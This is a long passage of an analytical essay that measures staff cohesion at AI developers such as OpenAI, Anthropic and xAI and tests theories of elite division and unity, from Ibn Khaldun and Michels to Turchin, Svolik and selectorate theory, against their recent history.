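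Employees may not answer a survey honestly if they think managers can identify them. An outside organisation could run the survey and publish only the results for large groups. It could also use randomised response, in which each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. No single "yes" incriminates anybody, because it may have come from the coin. If 60% answer "yes" to "Have you kept quiet about a safety problem?", about 50 points come from people whose coin landed heads. The other 10 come from the half who told the truth, so the real share is about 20%. This method needs more respondents than a direct question to give an equally precise answer, so it suits a company of 5,000 better than a team of 12.

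Open letters are public and dated, and false names aside, their signatures are easy to count. But they are a very rough measure of cohesion, because people sign for different reasons, as they did at OpenAI in 2023, and those who don't sign may be content or afraid.

A letter is also weaker evidence of a split if the company's leaders agree with it. In September, Fortune (2026) described employees of AI developers as "breaking ranks" over the dangers of the technology. The same article reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called a race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it down. A researcher who signs a petition for a slower pace may therefore agree with the company's leaders. A letter is better evidence of a split when its signatories ask management to reverse a specific decision and management refuses.

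### A short list of indicators

A developer, or an outsider with access to its records, could learn a good deal about its cohesion from the six indicators in this table. The warning levels are rough starting points that no study has established. A company with several years of its own data should replace them.

| Indicator | Who could collect it | What would count as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year retention of research and engineering hires | The company; outsiders approximately | A fall of ten points from one year's hires to the next |
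| Exits and lost jobs in a fixed list of 40 leading people | Outsiders | Eight or more in 12 months |
| Group exits | Outsiders | Two cases in a year of three or more people leaving one team for the same place within 90 days |
| Survival of newly formed teams | The company; outsiders for announced teams | Fewer than half still exist after a year |
| Register of internal commitments | An auditor | Managers drop any safety commitment without telling the people it was made to |
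| Anonymous survey on carrying out decisions and objecting safely | An outside organisation | A fall of ten points, or one division far below the rest |

Simple statistics can help set the levels. If 10% of leading people normally leave each year, a list of 40 would lose four on average. It would lose eight or more by chance only about 4% of the time, again assuming that they decide independently. Chance affects retention rates more when groups are small. With 100 hires a year and retention near 80%, chance alone would produce a ten-point fall about one time in 25, but with 300 hires it would almost never do so.

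A single warning sign should prompt further questions before anyone concludes that a lab's cohesion is weakening. A lab that closes several teams after a planned change of strategy may still be healthy if its survey results remain steady. Falling survey results combined with several dropped commitments would be more serious, even if nobody had resigned.

The list would have missed some of the most important cases. In October 2023 OpenAI's turnover gave little sign of trouble, and a survey of about 770 people would not have revealed what four directors thought of the chief executive, Sam Altman. There are too few people at the top for statistics, but confidential interviews with the executives and directors might have helped, since Murati had put her complaints to Altman in writing a year earlier.

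### Gaming, and people who stay for their shares

Managers who know how outsiders judge them will try to look good. If the measure is "regrettable attrition", they can label a departure as one they don't regret. Anthropic's regrettable attrition was 1%, while Zeki's data imply total attrition of about 7% among its researchers and engineers. The two figures don't cover the same people and period, so the gap is not evidence of manipulation, but Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its total attrition too.

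Managers can also postpone an exit by making somebody an adviser or giving them "special projects", so the count for the list of 40 should include people who lose their roles as well as those who resign. Outsiders should choose the names at the start of the year, because managers who could revise the list later could remove people just before they left. Renaming a team instead of closing it is harder to prevent, but an auditor could check whether the same people still do the same work.

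Low turnover caused by unvested shares may be the hardest problem, though it involves no deception. A researcher who has lost all confidence in her company's leaders may stay for another 18 months, and count as retained, because leaving would cost her several million dollars. Analysts could compare people of similar rank and length of service who have very different amounts of unvested stock. If only those with a lot of it are staying, loyalty probably isn't the reason. A survey could also ask staff whether they would stay if their shares became worthless, which is a version of the question Anthropic asks job candidates.

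Researchers could use Anthropic's listing to separate the two motives, because the company will lift its restrictions on share sales in stages. The restrictions cover former employees as well as current ones, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, so resigning early doesn't let anybody sell sooner. Employees who leave lose their unvested shares but keep their vested ones. The sale dates matter mainly because some people will want cash before they quit.

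Shareholders of all kinds could become free to sell up to 1.7 billion shares just after the 2026 annual results, and up to 3 billion more after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or by mid-May at the latest. After the early sales, most employees must fix the date, price and number of shares in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days before selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Employees could therefore leave well after their shares become free to sell, and a count of departures that stopped after a few weeks would miss them. If attrition stays close to its current level through the end of 2027, the claim that people stay for the mission will be much more credible. If it jumps among people who have just sold, the shares probably kept many of them there.

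## Theories of why elites divide, applied to AI developers

Ibn Khaldun, a North African historian and judge, argued in 1377 that wealth weakens loyalty, as part of a general theory of why dynasties fall. Robert Michels explained in 1911 why a few people come to run organisations whose members believe in equality, and Peter Turchin now argues that societies become unstable when too many people compete for leading positions. All three wrote about elites. At an AI developer, the elite are the few people whose support its leaders can't easily do without, such as founders, executives, directors and leading researchers.

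Ibn Khaldun, Michels and Turchin wrote about dynasties, parties and states, not companies. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to apply their theories to what happens inside an AI developer. You On AI's *Elite Overproduction*, an online guide, comes closest, but it uses Turchin's theory to discuss educated workers whose jobs AI takes over. Comparisons with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers are therefore speculative, and the theorists might have rejected them.

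### Ibn Khaldun on hardship and wealth

In *The Muqaddimah* (abridged English edition, 1967), Ibn Khaldun used the word *asabiyya* for the solidarity that lets people act together. The Schumacher Center for a New Economics explains that the word had meant attachment to one's tribe until he widened it to cover people with long and close cultural ties.

In Ibn Khaldun's account, solidarity forms where life is hard. Desert nomads survive only if their relatives will fight for them, so they stick together, and this lets them conquer richer populations. Once in power, they can afford luxury. ZNetwork's *The Political Economy of Ibn Khaldun’s Philosophy of History in the Muqaddimah* puts the cycle at about 120 years, or about three generations. The first generation keeps the habits of the desert, and the second grows up in comfort but knew the founders. The third has forgotten how the family came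 to power and spends more than it can raise in taxes.

At first the ruler shares power with the relatives who fought beside him. Later he wants it for himself, sees them as rivals and hires outsiders to protect him from them. The outsiders serve for pay, so the dynasty has few loyal defenders when a poorer and more united group attacks.

A company's new hires resemble a later generation because they missed the difficult early years. These generations can be very short. At Anthropic, someone who joined in 2024 was a veteran by 2026. If the theory holds for companies, a group that formed in difficult conditions should stay together longer than one that started rich. Loyalty should weaken once the early staff have money, and the latest hires should be the least loyal.

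The start-ups fit the first part of this theory fairly well. Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion within five months of its launch and lost three co-founders within a year. Anthropic's founders gave up secure jobs at OpenAI and have all stayed. But "hardship" overstates what they had gone through together, which was a dispute with OpenAI's leaders. They were well-paid scientists, and their new company found wealthy investors within months.

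Ibn Khaldun's claim about wealth fits the evidence less well. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat joined Google in its early years, and its stock-market listing in 2004 presumably made them very rich, yet both worked there for another 22 years. At OpenAI, some employees saw the recent share sale as a chance to leave, but people with $10 million would feel freer to quit even if his theory were wrong. The theory also predicts that those who stay will become less willing to make sacrifices for the group. Checking that would require a staff survey, and no developer seems to have published a suitable one.

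At DeepMind, as at the Silicon Valley firms that Baron and his colleagues studied, long-serving staff seem to have minded change the most, so the latest hires don't seem to be the least loyal. The long-serving staff may have been very loyal to the company as it used to be.

Ibn Khaldun's description of rulers fits some cases better. Musk lost all his co-founders at xAI and brought in outsiders. Altman has outlasted most of OpenAI's other founders, and several executives he brought in from elsewhere left within two years. But Greg Brockman, another co-founder, gained a lot of power in 2026.

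Google's recovery doesn't fit the end of Ibn Khaldun's cycle. He compared an old dynasty to an old body, which doesn't become young again. OpenAI was much smaller than Google when it overtook it in 2022, much as the nomads in his theory overtake a dynasty, but Google was back near the top by late 2025. Much of an AI developer's strength is in its chips and money, which depend less on solidarity than a desert army did.

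### Michels on organisations that believe in equality

Michels, a German sociologist, belonged to his country's Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907 and made it the main case in his book *Political Parties*. The party had about a million members and was committed to equality, so if a few officials could take control of it, they could probably take control of any organization.

Michels summed up his theory as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from the English edition of his book, starts from the claim that democracy is impossible without organisation. But a million members can't run an office, so they need full-time officials. The encyclopedia article *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* explains that members could in theory control these officials through conferences of delegates, but in practice the officials know more than the delegates and gain experience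 that nobody else has. The officials also come to depend on the party for their income and standing, and end up protecting it instead of working for the revolution.

Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticizes Michels but accepts that professional functionaries at least tend to dominate large parties. It adds that workers who become full-time politicians usually stop being working class. A tendency is a weaker claim than Michels's "iron law" and much easier to defend.

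The independent directors of OpenAI's non-profit in 2023 were in roughly the position of Michels's delegates, because they had other jobs and relied on the executives for information. AI developers never promised to be democracies, though, so it would be unreasonable to accuse them of failing to be democratic.

When those directors did use their power, executives told them that OpenAI's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. That argument is close to what Michels meant by an organisation becoming an end in itself. He also noticed that party leaders who met resistance would offer to resign, to remind the members how much they needed them, whereas at OpenAI the staff threatened to resign on Altman's behalf.

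Competition could also explain much of the same history, because a developer needs a great deal of money to keep up with its rivals. Michels instead attributed an organisation's drift from its mission to the interests of its own officials. If he was right, a developer with no rivals would drift too, but no frontier developer has been without rivals for long enough to check. DeepMind fits his theory badly, because its leaders wanted it to be more like a non-profit and its owner refused.

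Anthropic's rules give a few people control through the founders' special share, so this control did not develop over time. Michels would probably have had more doubts about the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees must learn what the models can do largely from the people they oversee, so on his theory they would gradually come to see things the founders' way. They could prove him wrong by blocking something the founders badly wanted, such as a major release.

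Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist of the same period, agreed that a few people always rule but was more interested in how one ruling group replaces another. In his theory of the circulation of elites, a ruling group lasts as long as it keeps admitting capable outsiders and dropping incapable members. If it closes itself off, capable people accumulate outside and eventually overthrow it. AI researchers move between developers so quickly that few have to wait outside for long. Luke Metz worked for three developers in 2026. Anthropic's seven founders look more like a closed group, although they brought in a chief technology officer from Stripe.

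### Turchin's formula

Scheidel (2026) writes in *Toward a new universal history?* that Ibn Khaldun has been prominent in Turchin's thinking. Turchin, who trained as a zoologist, applies the mathematics of animal populations to human societies. His structural-demographic theory builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone and traces pressure for revolt to the general population, the elites and the state. He used it to explain American history in *Ages of Discord* (2016).

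Elite overproduction is Turchin's term for having more elites and would-be elites than a society has positions for. He thinks it lowers the average elite income and turns some of the frustrated aspirants into radicals. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, gives a formula for the resulting pressure, which he calls elite mobilisation potential:

EMP = (1/ε) × *E*/(*sN*)

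The stress index in the 2016 book has the same elite term, according to the blog post *age of discord math* (2024). The right-hand column of this table is a guess at how the symbols might apply to a company and doesn't come from Turchin.

| Symbol | Turchin's meaning | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | Number of elites | People who hold a leading post or seriously want one |
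| *N* | Total population | All staff |
| *s* | Government employees per head of population | Leading posts per employee |
| *sN* | Number of government posts | Number of leading posts |
| ε | Average elite income divided by GDP per capita | Average pay of the people in *E* divided by average pay at the company |

Turchin multiplies elite mobilisation potential (EMP) by two other quantities to get his Political Stress Indicator. The first rises as wages fall and as urbanisation and the share of people in their twenties increase. The second rises with government debt and public distrust of the state.

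Suppose an invented company has 1,000 employees and 20 leading posts, so *s* is 0.02. Sixty people hold or want those posts, three per post, and they earn on average five times as much as the typical employee. EMP is therefore 3/5, or 0.6. A few years later the company has the same headcount and number of leading posts, but 120 people hold or want them, six per post, and now earn on average ten times as much as the typical employee. EMP is still 0.6, or 6/10. If their relative pay had not risen, EMP would have doubled to 1.2.

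This would be very unusual in one of Turchin's states. There, the elites share whatever the economy produces beyond workers' wages, so

ε = (1 − λ*w*)/*e*

where *w* is the average worker's wage divided by GDP per capita, λ is the share of the population in work (about half) and *e* is *E*/*N*. If the elites double in number while *w* stays the same, each of them gets half as much. Putting this into the first formula gives EMP = *e*²/(*s*(1 − λ*w*)), so twice as many elites means four times the pressure. An AI developer can escape this for a while, because investors supply much of the extra pay.

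High pay doesn't seem to have kept AI developers' leading people as content as it should have if the formula worked for these companies. Axios reported in August 2026 that keeping elite researchers was almost as difficult as hiring them, even with enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources.

The pay benchmark may be part of the problem. A researcher at OpenAI probably compares her pay with Meta's latest offer, not with OpenAI's average salary. If her pay doubles while outside offers triple, her relative pay falls by a third. With twice as many aspirants per post, EMP triples instead of staying flat.

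Averages can also hide inequality among aspirants. Suppose 12 of the 120 aspirants earn 82 times the company average and the other 108 earn only twice the average. Their mean relative pay is still ten and EMP is still 0.6, but nine in ten aspirants now earn far less, relative to the company average, than the average aspirant did before. Turchin describes a similar pattern in the United States after 1840, when top incomes kept climbing while large parts of the elite fell behind. Meta's offers in 2025 also went to a small number of people.

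Companies also raise pay because people are leaving, so pay and departures could rise together even if every raise persuaded somebody to stay. And money can't replace some things researchers want. For people like Jerry Tworek, the scarce "posts" are probably projects with enough computing power rather than titles, and a higher salary at OpenAI would not have given him that computing power.

### Objections to Turchin, and his replies

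The historian Bret Devereaux objects, in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday* (2021), that people are not interchangeable. Models of gases and beetles work because individual differences cancel out in large numbers. Devereaux thinks they often don't cancel out in history, citing Chinggis Khan. Steppe peoples had fought with the same technology for some two thousand years, but only he united the steppe so completely, and without him it might never have happened.

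This objection is much stronger for AI developers than for states. A large country may have many thousands of elites, so some of their differences could average out. OpenAI's board had only six members in 2023, and the result changed when one of them changed his mind.

Devereaux also doubts that anybody can count elites in the distant past. Estimates of the population of Roman Italy range from about 5 million to three or four times that, and the only figure for the size of the top census class is from 225 BC. In *on testing theories in history*, Turchin answered a later criticism from Devereaux by saying that the main test of his theory is the United States since 1789. The American data are much better, but they come from only one country.

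The blogger Scott Alexander checked some of those data for Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) and found them basically accurate. He couldn't rule out that Turchin had picked data series that suited his theory, and he wrote that the mathematical model "seems really made-up". He also noticed that Turchin's 50-year cycle of violence has no peak around 1820, when one was due. Turchin explains that Americans were too prosperous and united at the time, but similar explanations could be used to defend almost any proposed cycle against missing peaks.

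Turchin, in *Why Theory Is Important*, replied that he takes his variables from the theory rather than searching thousands of data series for a match. He admitted that the United States has been through only one and a half cycles, but he published the theory's predictions in 2009, before testing them on America, so he considers it a new case. His reply is convincing about the choice of variables but less so about how he measures them. Someone who knows American history can still choose which numbers represent elite competition, and one that Turchin chose was the cost of going to Yale.

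Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* objects that Turchin sometimes defines elites as people with high incomes and sometimes as only those in rare positions such as elected office. The article argues that American graduates are doing well financially, and that there have always been more would-be actors and professors than jobs for them. It also points out that in Turchin's own data, unrest in four northern states peaked around 1825 to 1835, not in the 1850s, when pressure rises fastest in his model.

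Anyone who used the formula on an AI developer would face the same difficulty. In the invented company, counting 180 people as aspirants instead of 120 would raise EMP from 0.6 to 0.9 if their average pay were the same, even though nothing at the company had changed. Persuasion adds that some people in the technology industry use "surplus elite" to mean almost the opposite, overpaid managers who don't deserve their posts. One of Axios's sources described OpenAI's departing executives in much the same way. A company might need to remove such managers, whereas Turchin's theory is about capable people who can't get in.

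Statistical critics have had more success against work based on Seshat, a database of past societies that Turchin helped to build. A 2019 paper in *Nature* used it to argue that belief in moralising gods coincided with the growth of very large societies. LSE's *a fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* reports that 61% of the observations about such gods were "unknown", and that the researchers had treated these as an absence of belief. They retracted the paper but maintain in a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, that the main findings hold. Turchin called the first attempt flawed. The dispute doesn't directly concern elite overproduction, but outsiders' data on AI developers also have many gaps, and filling them with a convenient assumption could easily decide the result.

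Turchin's best evidence is probably a forecast. In 2010 he predicted growing instability in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. His *Age of Discord II* cites his later finding with Andrey Korotayev that demonstrations and riots did increase dramatically. But he was assessing his own prediction, and the increase doesn't prove that surplus elites caused it. He is also more modest about the theory than some of his critics suggest. His *Structural-Demographic Theory* summarises a 2023 paper he wrote with Daniel Hoyer, which describes the theory as "likely to fail in many ways" and proposes to learn from the failures.

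### Founding a new company

Turchin assumes that the number of positions of real social power stays "more or less fixed". A leading AI researcher who loses an argument can create such a position by founding a company. Noblemen who lost power struggles could rarely found new kingdoms, although a few younger sons of Norman families did something similar in southern Italy.

In the invented company, 120 people were competing for 20 leading posts, or six per post. If ten of them leave and start a company with ten leading posts, the old company has 110 people for 20 posts, or 5.5 per post, and the two companies together have 120 people for 30 posts, or four per post. If the ten had joined an existing rival instead, the industry-wide ratio would still be six. Founding a company therefore reduces competition for leading posts across the industry, while ordinary exit, in Hirschman's sense, does not.

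This would explain why surplus leaders at AI developers mostly produce splits instead of long internal fights. Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab, Discovery Loop and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence all began as splits. By April 2025 investors valued Sutskever's company at $32 billion although it had released no product, according to *AI Culture*, an anonymous online page. But most of these founders already held leading posts when they left. They seem to have wanted a different kind of work or more control over it, so Turchin's theory of frustrated aspirants who can't get elite positions doesn't describe them very well.

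A new company may also have fewer chips for its founders than the larger lab they left, even if they left because that lab refused to give them enough. The investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that the "daunting costs" of building a model lab had at one point led to consolidation around five "finalists", which were OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic with Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI. Discovery Loop still gets computing power from Google.

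Some disputes are also over things that people couldn't get by founding a start-up. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors and executives fought over control of OpenAI itself, including its staff, its models and its agreement with Microsoft. The researchers who campaigned in 2026 wanted the whole industry to slow down, and founding another AI company would only have added a competitor. These two conflicts looked more like political struggles than any others at OpenAI, as we'd expect if people fight from within mainly when founding a company wouldn't get them what they want.

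If that's right, internal conflict should increase when investors become less generous. OpenAI had to lower the valuation it was seeking in late 2026, but investors still backed Discovery Loop that December, so famous scientists could still start companies. Less famous ones may lose that option sooner. Successful start-ups could also make the problem worse in the long run, because each one encourages more researchers to think they should be running a lab.

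A split can also reduce conflict inside the company that people leave while increasing the competitive pressure on it. OpenAI came under such pressure when Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, later succeeded.

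## Theories of why ruling groups hold together, applied to AI developers

When founders leave to start a rival, some sociologists would expect the people who stay to grow closer because they worry about the new competitor. Their theories, like those about why elites divide, come mostly from studies of parties, movements and states.

### A common enemy

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued early in the twentieth century that conflict with outsiders makes a group more united and more centralised. According to *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, a group can leave its parts a good deal of freedom in peacetime but has to concentrate its energies once a struggle breaks out.

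Coser (1956), in *The Functions of Social Conflict*, developed Simmel's idea and argued that a group in a long struggle demands so much commitment that it tolerates only small disagreements. When a larger one surfaces, the group tends to split or force the dissenters out. Coser expected quarrels to be most intense in close-knit groups, where people hold back complaints to protect their relationships. When they do fall out, they fight about those complaints as well as the issue that started the quarrel.

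The evidence that enemies unite a group is mixed. Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed studies from four disciplines and found that the effect depended on other factors. Scholars usually take three conditions from his review: the group already had some solidarity, the threat affects all its members, and its leaders can respond.

Later work also stresses what a group was like before it came under pressure. McLauchlin and Pearlman (2012), in *Out-Group Conflict, In-Group Unity?*, argue that repression of ethnic and nationalist movements amplifies the cooperation or conflict already within them. Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, found that Americans' responses to foreign threats reflect the political situation at home. In the survey experiments in *Us And Them* (2025), vivid foreign threats alone did not make Americans less polarised.

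For AI developers, this suggests that a rival's success should unite a company if its people already trust each other, and otherwise divide it. Google's Gemini researchers, many of whom had presumably worked together for years, hung a dismissive report about their lab at their desks for motivation. Meta responded to Llama 4's poor reception by putting a new team above the old one, and the newcomers were soon at odds with long-serving executives.

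OpenAI is harder to explain. Rival coding tools led its staff to build Codex in seven weeks, but within a year Gemini 3 led to a "code red", and Jerry Tworek left the next month. The company was much the same both times, but the second threat did not affect everyone equally. Codex gave people something new to build, whereas the code red meant some had to put their own projects aside.

A rival AI company also threatens people less evenly than an army at the border, which endangers nearly everyone behind it. OpenAI threatens Google's search business, but it may also want to hire the Google engineer who works on search, and its offer becomes more attractive as OpenAI does better. OpenAI's success is partly an opportunity for her, but more clearly a threat to colleagues whom no rival wants to hire and to people whose unvested shares would lose value. A rival's success should therefore unite the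 finance department more than the leading researchers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

A shared threat can unite workers against their managers when the managers are its source. *Workers under stress* cites research from the Second World War in which people under stress seemed to band together. It also describes how workers who are pressed to produce more face the threat of lost raises, worse jobs or dismissal. Engineers on 60-hour weeks may well band together against whoever set the deadline, which would make their team more cohesive but the company as a whole less cohesive.

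Coser's prediction about dissent fits OpenAI fairly well. Anthropic began as a split from OpenAI, and OpenAI appears to have forced out dissenters in the dismissals of October 2026, although it denies that. The prediction fits Anthropic less well, because the company let Evan Hubinger say publicly that it had no plan for controlling superintelligent AI, even though its founders are a close group in a continuous struggle with rivals.

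Coser used the term "safety valve" for customs that let people release their anger without changing what caused it. Posting on X may sometimes work this way. A researcher who criticises the release schedule there may feel better even though the schedule stays the same. But some of the criticism in 2026 probably did change company policy.

### Parties that fought their way to power

In *Beyond Patronage*, Levitsky and Way (2010) asked why some ruling parties survive crises that destroy others. Many parties keep their politicians loyal through patronage (jobs and favours). This works while everyone expects the party to stay in power. Once a crisis puts that in doubt, politicians who want future favours have a reason to defect, and each defection gives others more reason to follow.

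Zambia's ruling party, UNIP, came to power through a mostly peaceful transition and relied on patronage. After the economy shrank by nearly 20% between 1981 and 1986 and a strong opposition movement formed in 1990, UNIP's politicians deserted in large numbers. One defector said that "only a stupid fly … follows a dead body to the grave." Twenty of the opposition's candidates in the 1991 election were current or former UNIP members of parliament.

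The ruling parties of Mozambique and Zimbabwe, which had both won power after years of armed struggle, stayed intact through crises that were arguably worse. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way (2022) think such a struggle helps because people who fought or went to prison together stay loyal to each other, and because it produces leaders with enough authority to impose discipline. The party's own fighters also go on to run the army and police. Levitsky and Way report that 71% of revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19% of other authoritarian regimes, but they count only twenty revolutionary cases since 1900.

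Unvested shares are the nearest thing to patronage at an AI developer. If the theory carries over, a company that relies on unvested shares should keep its staff while they expect its value to rise and lose many of them quickly once they expect it to fall. The OpenAI staff letter of 2023 looks a little like the rush out of UNIP, because employees joined the side that seemed more likely to have a future. Thinking Machines Lab is a case against the theory, because several members of its founding team left while it was reportedly discussing a much higher valuation with investors.

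Levitsky and Way (2012) expect regimes that combine patronage with a violent past to last longest. Anthropic's valuable shares work like patronage, but the closest it has to a violent past is its founding dispute, which was far milder than a guerrilla war. A large and lasting fall in its share price would show whether that history keeps people at the company when their shares no longer give them a reason to stay.

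Levitsky and Way also say that the effect of a violent past has a "best before" date, because later generations have weaker ties and less authority. Most of Anthropic's staff know about the break with OpenAI only secondhand, although the people who lived through it still run the company.

Dan Slater's *Ordering Power* (2010), which compares seven countries in Southeast Asia, puts more weight on fear. Elites usually dislike paying taxes and taking orders. Slater argued that they accepted both when unrest threatened all of them and they thought only a stronger state could contain it. He called this bargain a "protection pact". In Malaysia, left-wing unrest in the cities and deadly ethnic riots in 1969 persuaded politicians, officials and business owners to support a more powerful government. Elites who support a government mainly for what it hands out are less reliable, and may withdraw their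 support when the money runs short.

A competitor can't be a danger of this kind to people who could go and work there. Dangerous AI might be, because changing employers doesn't protect anyone from it. In the summer and autumn of 2026, hundreds of employees and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic all supported pacing AI development, the sort of agreement Slater's theory predicts. But OpenAI's managers and researchers still fell out over how much outside evaluators should see. Slater's elites could also hand power to an existing state, whereas AI developers have no common authority that can slow them all down, and they compete with each other while they wait for one.

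### When a threat to remove the leader is credible

The political scientist Milan Svolik found that dictators have more to fear from their colleagues than from crowds. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish how 303 of them fell:

| What ended the leader's rule | Leaders |
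|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 |
| Popular uprising | 32 |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 |
| Assassination | 20 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 |

Insiders removed two-thirds of dictators, not counting those who died naturally or lost power under the regime's own rules.

In Svolik's model, a dictator needs allies to govern but would like to take some of their power. No court can make him keep his promises to them. Only their threat to remove him can restrain him, and they know that an attempt might fail.

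A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the dictator can exploit this. Suppose the allies hold power worth 100. A rebellion has an 80% chance of preserving all of it, but if it fails they lose everything, so rebelling is worth 80 to them on average. They do nothing if the dictator takes 10, because they still have 90, but they rebel if he takes 30 and leaves them with 70. A careful dictator therefore takes 10, waits and tries again, and each time the allies are weaker and less likely to win.

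Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* distinguishes "contested" dictatorships, where the leader's allies can still threaten him, from "established" ones, where they no longer can. Few dictators become established, because a failed attempt to do so can end their rule. Those who do, such as Stalin, usually stay in power until something other than their inner circle removes them.

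Secrecy makes the allies' position worse because they may mistake a harmless act by the leader for an attempt to take their power, and start a needless confrontation. Committees with regular meetings and fixed rules reduce this risk by making breaches easier to notice. But Svolik argues that such committees restrain a leader only if the other members could remove him. China's collective leadership worked under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who were first among equals, but not under Mao Zedong. Other political scientists doubt that secrecy matters so much, since insiders usually notice when a leader moves against a rival.

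The model describes OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 quite well. The directors' threat was not credible because the company couldn't run without people who opposed them. The directors also relied heavily on what Sam Altman's executives told them. Under those conditions, a board could easily remove a chief executive by mistake or fail to remove one it should have removed.

Svolik's reasoning also suggests that a leader who survives a removal will be stronger afterwards, because everyone has learned how weak the threat was. Altman's main critics among the executives, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, did leave within a year. But OpenAI's researchers could still put pressure on its leaders in 2026, and its investors were able to refuse the valuation it wanted.

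xAI looks more like an established dictatorship. Nobody is known to have challenged Musk's position, and his co-founders left instead. Anthropic's seven founders, with their nearly equal stakes and equal votes, are much closer to the balanced group in Svolik's account of China under Jiang and Hu.

Dictators and their allies risk prison or death, while a chief executive who loses his job can find another. Altman had an offer from Microsoft within days of being fired. Courts can also enforce contracts between founders, investors and directors. Because failure is so much less dangerous, attempts to remove a chief executive should be more common than coups. Yet among these six developers, only OpenAI's directors seem to have made a serious attempt, which may be because leaving is easier.

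### Formal votes and necessary support

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues explained loyalty differently in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their selectorate theory defines the selectorate, *S*, as everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, *S* may be millions of people and *W* a few hundred.

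Suppose the leader divides rewards worth *R* equally among the coalition, so each member gets *R*/*W*. A challenger asks one of them to change sides. Once in power, the challenger can rebuild the coalition from anyone in the selectorate, so the defector's chance of a lasting place is only about *W*/*S*. The expected reward after defecting is therefore

(*W*/*S*) × (*R*/*W*) = *R*/*S*.

With a coalition of 10, a selectorate of 1,000 and rewards of 100 a year, a loyal member gets 10 a year and a defector can expect 0.1. With a selectorate of only 20, the defector can expect 5. When the coalition is small relative to the selectorate (a small *W*/*S*), its members are loyal because the leader can easily replace them. A leader with a large coalition doesn't have enough to reward everyone individually and has to rely more on things that benefit the whole population, such as good government.

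At OpenAI in 2023, the formal selectorate was the board. Dismissing Altman took four of the six votes, so he needed three, including his own, to survive. That *W*/*S* of one half is high, so the theory would predict weak loyalty, and Altman did lose the vote when one colleague changed sides. But the independent directors had no shares in the company, so fear of losing their rewards could hardly have kept them loyal anyway.

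The people with votes were mostly not the people whose support the company needed:

| Person or group | Votes on the dismissal | What the company needed from them | Position by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner | Three, for | Oversight, but no daily work | Accepted Altman's return |
| Sutskever | One, for | Leadership of the scientists | Had changed sides |
| Altman and Brockman | Two, outvoted | Management and ties to investors | Back at the company |
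| Murati | None | Running the company in the meantime | Supported Altman |
| Microsoft | None | Money and computing power | Offered Altman and his staff jobs |
| About 770 employees | None | Nearly all the work | Roughly 97% signed the letter |

A board could have tested its position beforehand by drawing up a similar table and estimating how many people in the third column would still be at work on Monday.

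The theory does not easily explain the staff's behavior. OpenAI needed most of them, so if they were the real selectorate, *W*/*S* was large and they should have felt free to accept a new leader, yet nearly all of them backed Altman. They may have wanted the company to survive, which would benefit them all, and thought only his return would secure that. Microsoft's offer also removed the uncertainty that normally keeps people from defecting, because they could expect to have jobs under Altman whether or not the board gave way.

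xAI presents the opposite problem. Musk needed the support of very few people and could recruit replacements from across the industry, so his co-founders should have been extremely loyal. All eleven left. Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict the theory, which defines disloyalty as backing a challenger. But a politician who loses his place in a dictator's coalition may lose everything, whereas most of Musk's co-founders could find work or funding elsewhere. Most American employees work "at will", which means they can resign at any time and the company can generally dismiss them at any time. Fear of replacement is a weak source of loyalty when the person who might be replaced has other offers.

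### Agreements between rivals

"Elite Settlements" (1987), by Michael Burton and John Higley, describes rare occasions when leaders of factions that had fought for years quickly negotiated a compromise on their basic disagreements. It compares England in 1688–89, Sweden in 1809, and Colombia and Venezuela in the late 1950s. In each case, the factions had been through a costly conflict that neither side clearly won before a crisis frightened both. A few experienced leaders then negotiated, largely in private, and put the main points in writing.

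The rivals still disagreed afterwards, but about policy and under rules they all accepted. In Venezuela, the main parties agreed in 1958 to respect the result of the coming election and share government posts whoever won. Their arrangement lasted about forty years. It also excluded the Communists, so an agreement can keep the peace among its signatories at the expense of those left out.

Applied to companies, the theory suggests that a quarrel will stay settled only if both sides keep a place in the organisation and agree how to handle the next one. The deal that brought Altman back to OpenAI only partly met this condition. Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board, but the other three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats, and Murati's complaints remained unresolved.

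Google's merger of its two AI groups came a little closer to a settlement, because the leaders of both groups kept senior posts for more than three years. But Google imposed the merger, and the two leaders had not been fighting each other. A parent company can also block a settlement, as Google did when it refused to give DeepMind more independence. Few outsiders had that power in Burton and Higley's cases.

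The 2017 negotiations among OpenAI's founders are a better example of a failed settlement. The founders had a chance to agree on who would control the company, but Musk left the board the following year and later sued the others.

Anthropic's founder agreement resembles a settlement on paper, with equal votes and a rule for deadlocks. But the founders made it before any known quarrel, when they already trusted each other. They may keep to it because they are friends, in which case the rules have had little effect so far. The lack of a feud did give them one advantage over the parties in the historical cases, because they could write the rules without knowing which of them would later benefit.

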